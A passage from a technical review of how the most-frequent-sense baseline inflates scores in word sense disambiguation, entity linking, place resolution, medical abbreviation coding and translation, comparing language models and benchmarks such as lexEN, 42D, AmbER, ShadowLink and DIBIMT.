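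| Labels | First-sense rule | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's minimum on LFS items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ALL) | 58.9% | 85.4% | 64.5% |
| Corrected in 2022 (ALL_NEW) | 61.3% | 91.8% | 78.8% |
| Corrected in 2026 (lexEN) | 61.6% | 95.6% | 88.5% |

Reviewers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 disputed it, so the last step was bound to favour GPT-5.5 and models like it. That step changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and only five from right to wrong, compared with 95 and 79 for BEM.

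However, Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and couldn't have influenced it. It gained 177 answers and lost 17. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, it scored 68.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 66.1%, so the corrections did not simply reproduce GPT-5.5's preferences. But the leading models also share mistakes. In the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", all three lexicographers took *negotiation* as the activity of negotiating, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all took it as a discussion. On the reviewed items, the models agreed with one another much more than with the lexicographers (kappa 0.79 against 0.55).

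GPT-5.5 made about half of its errors (roughly 104 of 214) on the reviewed items, which are only 6% of the test. In many of these errors, it confused senses that experts also find hard to separate. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% and the first-sense rule scored 76.6%. Even if all of GPT-5.5's remaining errors were on items that the rule also gets wrong, it would still be right on 94.4% of those items.

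The test sentences and their older labels have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. A model that repeated memorised labels should have lost points when the lexicographers changed those labels, but the leading models gained. This is good evidence that they were not simply copying the old answers, though they could still have benefited from seeing the texts or other discussions of the same passages. On WikiPortal, the set of newly labelled news sentences, GPT-4o scored 84.3 and ConSeC 82.2, which also suggests that GPT-4o's earlier result did not come from memorisation. There is no equivalent check on new text for the 2026 models.

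### Smaller models

Position matters much more for some small models. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, the average score of their 16 models fell from 76.5 to 74.7 and GPT-4o's fell from 82.3 to 81.3. Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, fell from 56.3 to 40.4. By the calculation above, its score would fall this much if it picked the first option for about 44% of the items. Phi-3.5-mini, with about four billion parameters, improved from 71.0 to 73.3, so size isn't the only factor.

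A model can score close to the baseline without following it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8% on lexEN, below the first-sense rule. Philippov and colleagues treat this as a sign that their test works, because another group measured 55.9% for the same model on similar data. But the model scored 73.3 on ALL_NEW with the prompt that Meconi and colleagues used, and 59.5 on 42D, where the first-sense rule scores zero. Different labels can't explain a gap of more than 14 points, since better labels usually raise a language model's score. The prompts probably matter more. SenseBench's main prompt is longer and asks for a number in a fixed format, which lowered the scores of even the larger Gemma 4 models by about a point. A low score on SenseBench can therefore reflect trouble with the format as well as with the meanings.

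Some weaker models also do better when they use more computation to answer. GPT-5 Nano scored 77.0% on lexEN at its lowest reasoning setting and 84.3% at its highest, which raises the lowest accuracy it could have on LFS items from 40% to 59%. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.6 points from a similar increase in reasoning.

### Training can bring the bias back

Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained three small language models further on FEWS, the set of dictionary quotations, and on SemCor, the standard labelled corpus. The table gives the models' scores before and after this training.

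| Model | ALL_NEW | 42D | hardEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 66.1 → 76.2 | 47.1 → 23.4 | 34.2 → 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.8 → 76.2 | 62.9 → 29.9 | 34.5 → 12.6 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.5 → 76.6 | 43.2 → 35.6 | 29.4 → 17.6 |

All three models improved on ALL_NEW and got worse on both difficult sets. Some of the loss on hardEN is expected, because it consists of items that systems trained on SemCor had got wrong. The loss on 42D is more informative, because its senses never occur in SemCor. After training, Gemma 3 4B got about 165 more of the 4,917 items in ALL_NEW right, but about 122 fewer of the 370 in 42D. All three training runs would have looked successful on ALL_NEW alone. The researchers conclude that the models had overfitted to frequent senses, and this seems right.

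The same study then tests BALANCER, a system designed to correct the imbalance in the prompt. BALANCER first removes senses that clearly don't fit the sentence. It then searches the web for two example sentences for each remaining sense, and a separate step checks that each sense has exactly two. Finally, a language model with no extra training chooses a sense. With BALANCER, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.8 to 86.0 on 42D, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 39.5 to 67.0 on hardEN.

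Sumanathilaka and colleagues attribute the gain to the equal number of examples. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o an uneven set of examples from SemCor, and its score on 42D fell to 70.3, below its score with no examples. This comparison is harsh because the right senses in 42D are all missing from SemCor, so only wrong senses could have examples. A fairer test would give every sense at least one example and vary only the balance. Web search without the checking step scored 74.3, which does suggest that complete and accurate examples matter.

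There are no results for BALANCER on ordinary text, so it is impossible to tell whether the system has become better at identifying rare senses or more likely to choose them in general. Either change would raise its score on 42D.

Small models can be trained without losing accuracy on rare senses. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, trained eight models of up to about four billion parameters on FEWS. In one version, each of 10,000 training examples included a larger model's explanation of why the right sense fits and the others don't, so the models had to consider every candidate before answering. The later BALANCER study lists 78.5 on 42D for this line of work, slightly above GPT-4o without examples and far above the 23 to 36 in the table. The training data and methods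 differ in several ways, so the explanations may not account for the whole gap. Three of the smallest models failed to learn the simpler reasoning the researchers tried first.

Better labels can also help. Philippov and colleagues built Glite LENS with the same design as BEM and only 298 million parameters, then trained it on GPT-5.5's labels for SemCor. It scored 87.4 on ALL_NEW, about four points more than GPT-4o.

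### Finding a sense without a list

All these tests include the correct sense among the options, so a model can pick the definition of a rare sense that it would never have produced on its own.

Meconi and colleagues removed the list and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to explain the marked word in their own words. An expert then judged the explanations.

| Source of the items | GPT-4o, good explanations | Llama 3.3 70B, good explanations |
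|---|---|---|
| ALL_NEW | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| WikiPortal | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 42D | 97.3% | 83.8% |

The two models perform about equally except on the rare senses. The percentages for 42D are consistent with a sample of 37 items, which would make the gap only five items, with 36 good explanations against 31. Still, we would expect such a gap if the weaker model relied more on common meanings.

These scores are higher than the same models' scores with a list, but they were judged by a different standard, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea that a list helps. A model choosing from the list has to decide between similar WordNet senses, but it can write a good explanation without doing so. The expert marked as wrong 6% of GPT-4o's dictionary-style definitions on ALL_NEW and 8% on 42D. GPT-4o also had to write new sentences using the word in the same sense. Given a sentence about people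 who ring church bells, it wrote one in which the "ringers" were chess players.

In another format, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) uses prompts like this, some of which still include numbered definitions. A model that always chose a word's most common meaning would answer "the same" for every pair, so it would be wrong only on pairs with different meanings.

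Recent reviews still describe rare senses as a weakness. Navigli writes that models often misclassify senses other than the predominant one, and *Inspicio* (2026), a review of finding senses in historical languages, says that even the strongest systems are imperfect on rare or subtle senses. Both reviews draw on studies of GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so they are better evidence about those models than about the top models on lexEN.

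Sense induction is a harder task, in which a system has to sort a word's uses into meanings without a dictionary. A model that explains single sentences well may still be unable to do this. If a word has 95 uses with one meaning and five with another, a system that puts all 100 in one group misplaces only five but misses the rare sense completely.

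## Does the same inflation appear with names, places, medical terms and translation?

Names, places, medical abbreviations and words in translation often have one dominant meaning too, so a rule that ignores context can also score well on them. Researchers find the most common answer by counting links for names, looking up populations for places, and counting coded records for medical terms.

### Names and Wikipedia links

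Entity linking means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base, usually a Wikipedia page. The frequency prior normally comes from Wikipedia's own links. Each link has a visible text, such as "Michael Jordan", and leads to one page. If *n*(*m*, *e*) is the number of links with the text *m* that lead to page *e*, the prior probability of *e* is

*P*(*e* | *m*) = *n*(*m*, *e*) / Σ *n*(*m*, *e*′),

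where the sum covers every page that links with this text lead to. If 950 of 1,000 such links led to the basketball player and the rest to a scientist and other namesakes, the rule would always answer with the basketball player.

*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) lists this rule's scores on ZELDA, a collection of test sets that supplies candidate pages for each name. The paper's own method, also called LELA, shortlists ten candidates and prompts a language model to reason about them and choose one, with no training for the task.

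| Test set | Most frequent entity | LELA with Qwen3-30B-A3B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA (news) | 63.5 | 84.2 | 20.7 |
| Tweeki (tweets) | 72.3 | 79.1 | 6.8 |
| Reddit posts | 83.4 | 83.9 | 0.5 |
| Reddit comments | 81.0 | 84.6 | 3.6 |
| WNED-CWEB (web pages) | 61.2 | 64.8 | 3.6 |
| WNED-WIKI (Wikipedia) | 65.1 | 87.5 | 22.4 |

The rule averages 71 on these six sets, slightly more than the 65.2 that WordNet's first sense scores on ALL. The language model scores almost the same on AIDA and the Reddit posts, but it beats the rule by 21 points on AIDA and by only half a point on the Reddit posts.

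### AmbER: several bearers of one name

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) tests search programs that find the Wikipedia page needed to answer a question. A program that returns the president's page for "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" may do so only because he is the most famous Lincoln. The test therefore also includes "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", which is about a trombonist.

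Chen and colleagues built such groups of questions, called AmbER sets, automatically from Wikidata, a database of facts about entities. For each shared name, the "head" is the bearer whose Wikipedia page had the most views in October 2019, and the others are the "tail". They kept only facts that apply to one bearer of the name, such as a sport or an instrument, and used templates to turn them into questions. There are 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about other things, such as films, songs and companies.

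The table shows how often each program ranked the right page first. "Whole sets" is the share of sets in which it did so for every question.

| Program | People: head | People: tail | People: whole sets | Other things: head | Other things: tail | Other things: whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 49.2 | 22.2 | 9.3 |
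| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 6.6 | 44.7 | 24.9 | 10.1 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 36.1 | 69.5 | 49.3 | 29.0 |

TF-IDF only matches words and has no popularity data, yet it does about four times as well on the head questions as on the tail questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that popular entities have longer pages, which may raise their word counts. SyntagRank's bias towards first senses is similar.

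Chen and colleagues do not report what a rule that always returns the head's page would score. Their totals imply that it would correctly answer about 45% of the questions about people and 52% of the others, since those are the shares that concern the head. TF-IDF, DPR and BLINK all scored lower on both collections. The comparison is a little unfair to these programs, because they had to search all of Wikipedia, while the rule starts with a list of the name's bearers. The rule would score zero on whole sets.

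The whole-set score is low partly because a set counts only if every question in it is answered correctly, which would lower the score even without a popularity effect. Bootleg answered 67.2% of the questions about people correctly, and a set has 2.84 questions on average. With randomly distributed errors, it would have completed about a third of the sets, close to the 36.1% it achieved. The difference between head and tail entities is better evidence of a bias toward famous entities.

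Seven people examined about 120 questions, choosing from three pages each time, and picked the right page for 100% of the questions about people and 97.9% of the others. The best programs scored 79.6% and 74.1% on the same choices. Some questions are odd, though, because the templates accept any alias in Wikidata, including "The Big Cactus" for the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal.

### ShadowLink: entities with a better-known namesake

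In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) call an entity "overshadowed" if a more common entity has the same name. Their test set, ShadowLink, takes 904 shared names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Its Top subset contains the most common entity with each name, and its Shadow subset contains a less common one. A third subset, Tail, has 904 obscure entities whose names are mostly unambiguous.

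The text comes from web pages that Wikipedia cites as references, because many linking programs had been trained on Wikipedia. Provatorova and colleagues searched these pages for an entity's full name and replaced it with the name it shares with other entities, so "John Smith" became "Smith". This method guarantees the right label but makes some sentences less natural.

They also wrote neutral sentences that give no clue about which entity is meant, such as "This reminded me of *m* today", where *m* stands for the name. A program's answer to these sentences shows its default for the name. The last column of the table gives the share of a program's wrong answers on Shadow that repeat this default, excluding cases where it gave no answer.

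| Program | Top (F1) | Shadow (F1) | Tail (F1) | Shadow errors that repeat the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 56 | 35 | 67 | 34% |
| WAT | 51 | 26 | 65 | 67% |
| GENRE | 42 | 26 | 93 | 59% |
| REL | 54 | 21 | 91 | 65% |

GENRE and REL did very well on obscure entities but badly on overshadowed ones, so obscurity alone does not explain why the Shadow items are hard. Provatorova and colleagues conclude that most errors on Shadow come from the programs' priors. Their figures support this for WAT, GENRE and REL, but only about a third of the errors made by the linking program AIDA (not the news test set of the same name) repeated its default. AIDA also scored highest on Shadow of the eight programs they tested.

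Two annotators judged a sample of 91 snippets. At least one of them found the context insufficient in 14 cases. On the rest, they averaged 95% on Top and 96% on Shadow. They chose between two entities, whereas the programs could answer with any page, so the comparison makes the programs look worse than they are. But the annotators did about equally well on both subsets, which suggests that the Shadow snippets are not inherently harder.

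ShadowLink ranks entities by the total number of Wikipedia links to their pages, regardless of the link text. ZELDA's prior also depends on the name, and the two rankings often differ. ZELDA's most-frequent-entity rule scores 14.9 on Shadow but only 41.3 on Top, where it would score close to 100 if both methods ranked the same entity first. Part of the loss occurs because ZELDA's candidate lists contain the right page for only 73.1% of the Top items and 56.7% of the Shadow items.

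### Language models on overshadowed names

Missing candidates can look like a bias towards famous entities, because less common pages are more likely to be missing from the candidate list. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022), which proposes a method for overshadowed entities, avoids this problem by leaving out ShadowLink items whose candidates did not include the right page.

Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, gave language models up to 16 candidates from different search methods. BM25 matches words, and VERBALIZED is a trained program that compares the name in its context with descriptions of entities. The table combines their results with those for LELA. Dividing each score by the share of items whose candidates included the right page gives a rough accuracy for the items the model could have got right. It is only rough because Polat and colleagues report F1 and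 let the models decline to answer.

| Candidates and chooser | Top: page on list | Top: score | Top: score ÷ share on list | Shadow: page on list | Shadow: score | Shadow: score ÷ share on list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZELDA list, most frequent entity | 73.1 | 41.3 | 56% | 56.7 | 14.9 | 26% |
| ZELDA list, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 67.0 | 92% | 56.7 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Wikipedia search, GPT-5.4-mini | 93.6 | 79.6 | 85% | 82.5 | 59.7 | 72% |
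| BM25, GPT-5.4-mini | 92.6 | 86.8 | 94% | 84.0 | 74.8 | 89% |
| VERBALIZED, GPT-5.4-mini | 89.6 | 84.8 | 95% | 95.4 | 83.8 | 88% |

When VERBALIZED's candidate list included the right page, GPT-5.4-mini scored about seven points higher on Top than on Shadow. Its overall scores on the two were almost the same because VERBALIZED found the right page more often for Shadow items. With ZELDA's list, the 18-point gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores is mostly due to missing candidates, and about six points remain after allowing for them.

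Polat and colleagues also found examples of the remaining bias in news text. In reports of sports matches, GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly took "England" to mean the country, although the national football team was among the candidates. The researchers examined only 30 cases, all chosen because the search methods had led to different answers, so the examples don't show how common the error is.

Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, compared small models that score each candidate separately with models that reason about the whole shortlist. Among models of about four billion parameters, the best scoring model averaged 81.0 across ZELDA, and a Gemma 4 model trained to reason averaged 80.4. On Shadow, the reasoning model led by 49.6 to 44.1. In the same setting, the best reasoning version corrected 2.9% of the scoring model's answers and turned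 3.0% from right to wrong. The average alone would make reasoning seem a waste of computing time, because it doesn't show the gain on Shadow.

### Places and their populations

Systems that find places in text first recognise the place names and then resolve each one to a location with coordinates, as *Enhancing spatial and textual analysis with EUPEG* (2020) describes. The most-frequent-answer baseline for the second step chooses the most populous place with that name in a gazetteer, a place database such as GeoNames. It therefore always resolves *Paris* to the capital of France, even when the text refers to the city in Texas.

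This rule is good enough for much of the news. *Are We There Yet?* (2020) concludes that the problem is probably solved for well-formatted articles about prominent places. The best system it tested, DM_NLP, had precision, recall and F1 above 0.91, and then used the population rule to locate the places with fairly small errors. The rule doesn't work for streets or mountains, which have no population, or with gazetteers that don't list populations.

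*A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018) reports a similar result for GeoWebNews, a set of news articles. CamCoder, a neural network, placed 94% to 95% of the 1,547 place names that a program had recognised correctly within 161 kilometres of the right location. The guide takes the small errors as a sign that the names were rarely ambiguous, so the high score is weak evidence that CamCoder can disambiguate names. The test also left out the hardest names, such as streets and festival venues, which made up about 8% of the total. With a limit of 161 kilometres, the wrong village can count as correct if it is near the right one.

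Milan Gritta and colleagues built WikToR so that the population rule would fail. It consists of the opening text of Wikipedia articles about places with ambiguous names, and a small town counts as much as a large city. If it had one article for each of four places with the same name, the rule would choose the most populous place all four times and be right once. With *n* such places, the rule would score 1/*n*, however large the biggest one is.

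WikToR's texts have a different weakness. An encyclopedia article about a town usually names the region and country in its first sentence, but a news story may mention the town only in passing. A system could therefore do well on WikToR by relying on that clue, yet do poorly on obscure towns in the news.

### Medical terms and concept codes

Software that analyzes clinical notes has to turn terms and abbreviations into standard codes. Researchers often use the concept codes of the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies. The abbreviation *pt* can mean patient, physical therapy or posterior tibial artery, and each meaning has its own code. Researchers often call an abbreviation's most common meaning the majority sense.

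In data from ShARe/CLEF 2013, a competition on clinical text, *pt* meant a patient in 89% of 137 uses and *ct* meant computed tomography in 95% of 82. The abbreviations *m*, *ekg* and *f* were similarly skewed toward one sense. Always choosing the majority sense would be right for about 90% of the 359 uses of these five abbreviations. This figure is somewhat high because the majority senses come from the same data.

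The organisers classed all five as having low ambiguity, even though *pt* had six meanings in the data. According to *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*, the competing systems coded more than 80% of the abbreviations that had little or no ambiguity reasonably well, but every system had low to modest accuracy on those with moderate or high ambiguity.

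Standard datasets can also omit ambiguity. Newman-Griffis, Divita and Desmet (2021), in *Ambiguity in medical concept normalization*, found much less ambiguity in benchmark sets of health records than in the UMLS. Many terms that could refer to several concepts refer to only one in the data. A lookup table that stores the right code for such a term is correct every time, just as any system is correct on a word with one listed sense.

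Language models have had mixed results on medical acronyms. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested LELA on GLADIS, in which a system must pick an acronym's full form from about 200 candidates on average. They compared LELA with a rule that picks the most popular full form and with AcroBERT, a smaller model trained on labelled examples from GLADIS.

| Type of text | Most popular full form | LELA with Qwen3-30B-A3B | AcroBERT, trained on GLADIS |
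|---|---|---|---|
| General | 53.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 |
| Scientific | 12.3 | 45.5 | 27.6 |
| Biomedical | 54.0 | 61.5 | 69.2 |

The language model made 57% fewer errors than the rule on general text but only 16% fewer on biomedical text. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 54.3 on biomedical text, about the same as the rule. AcroBERT did best there, possibly because it could learn from its training examples which full forms are common in medicine. LELA had no such examples, and its candidates were full forms without definitions.

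Choosing the most common answer is not always a strong baseline. It scored only 12.3 on the scientific acronyms, so the language model's score of 45.5 there is a larger improvement over the baseline than its 61.5 on biomedical text.

### Translation that follows the commonest sense

The word a translation system produces often shows which meaning it has given the source word, even though the system does not choose from a list of meanings. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", *shot* means a small drink, *goccio* in Italian, but some systems translate it as *sparo*, a gunshot. *DIBIMT* (Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that measures how often such errors use a more common meaning than the correct one.

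The benchmark contains about 600 short example sentences from WordNet and Wiktionary. It includes only words with at least three senses, and at most one sentence per sense from each source. Professional translators listed good and bad translations of each word in Chinese, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. A program looks for the listed words in a system's translation and marks it good or bad, or a miss if it finds neither. Accuracy is the number of good translations divided by the total number of good and bad ones.

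DeepL averaged 60.7% across the five languages, Google Translate 20.1%, and five freely available systems between 22.6% and 32.7%. ESCHER scored 66.3% on the English sentences, compared with 80.7% on ALL, which suggests the sentences are hard even for a system that only has to choose the English sense.

On average, 57% of the bad translations matched the word's most frequent sense, and 88% matched some sense more common than the right one. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what random errors would produce, which Campolungo and colleagues do not report. If the right sense is the least common of five, every wrong sense is more common, so any error on that word would count towards the 88%. The rate expected by chance would therefore be high in a test with many rare senses.

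The 57% is more convincing. Every word has at least three senses, so a system choosing at random among the wrong ones would pick the most frequent at most half the time, and less often for words with more senses. However, when a bad translation could express several senses, the researchers counted it as the most common of them, which raises the figure somewhat.

These percentages also cannot show which system is less biased. The most frequent sense accounted for 56% of DeepL's errors and 57% of Google Translate's. But DeepL made about half as many errors, so it wrongly chose the most frequent sense in about 22% of its scored translations, compared with 46% for Google Translate. Campolungo and colleagues therefore also calculated an error rate for each frequency rank and averaged those rates with equal weight, much as macro-averaging does with senses. DeepL's average error rate was 51%, and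 the other systems' were between 77% and 86%.

Accuracy ignores misses, which made up about 38% of the translations. Translators who checked a sample of misses found that some came from faults in the matching program or gaps in the word lists, but others were real errors, where the system had omitted words or produced a translation unrelated to the original. Because each system has different misses, their accuracy scores cover different sentences.

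The bias seems to come from the models themselves and not from the search for the most probable wording. The researchers paired bad translations from the five freely available systems with good ones, and the systems rated their own bad translations as more probable about 93% of the time.

Ordinary translation scores are unlikely to reveal these errors, because one wrong noun has little effect on the score of an otherwise correct sentence. In *DIBIMT*, an extended version of the benchmark, Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2025) conclude that standard evaluations are ineffective for measuring disambiguation. A word's usual translation can also change with the subject, as its most common sense does. In *DMDTEval*, Man, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe language models as strong translators in general but less satisfactory across several subject areas.

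### Matched pairs, filtered items and balanced samples

AmbER and ShadowLink match common and rare answers under the same name. If a name has two bearers with one item each, always picking the more famous bearer scores 50%, and so does always picking the other. If the set contained only the rare answers, always picking the less famous bearer would score 100%. Matching also ensures that both groups contain the same names, but the items can still differ in other ways, as the missing candidates in ShadowLink show.

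Filtering keeps only items where the prior gives the wrong answer, as Maru and colleagues did for 42D. It works on ordinary text and needs no matching example for each rare answer. But a different prior may still get many of the remaining items right. Provatorova and colleagues describe the two WNED sets as hard examples on which a simple baseline using priors had failed. In ZELDA, the most-frequent-entity rule scores 61.2 and 65.1 on those sets, about the same as its 63.5 on ordinary news. ZELDA's link counts and candidate lists probably differ from those used for the original selection. Anyone who uses a filtered set should therefore rerun the rule with the prior that current systems use.

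Balanced samples such as WikToR include about the same number of items for each meaning, whatever its frequency. They cover rare answers well, and a rule that always gives the most common answer does badly on them if there are many alternatives. Their drawback is that a hamlet or a nearly obsolete sense counts as much as a place or sense that people mention every day.

Matched pairs are the best of these designs for testing whether a system uses the context, because they penalise a fixed preference in either direction. None of the designs measures how accurate a system will be on ordinary text.

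Matched pairs are also the hardest to collect from real documents. In the ShARe/CLEF data, *ct* meant a thoracic drain in about two of its 82 uses. At that rate, finding 50 examples of the drain sense to pair with 50 of computed tomography would mean reading about 2,000 uses of *ct*.
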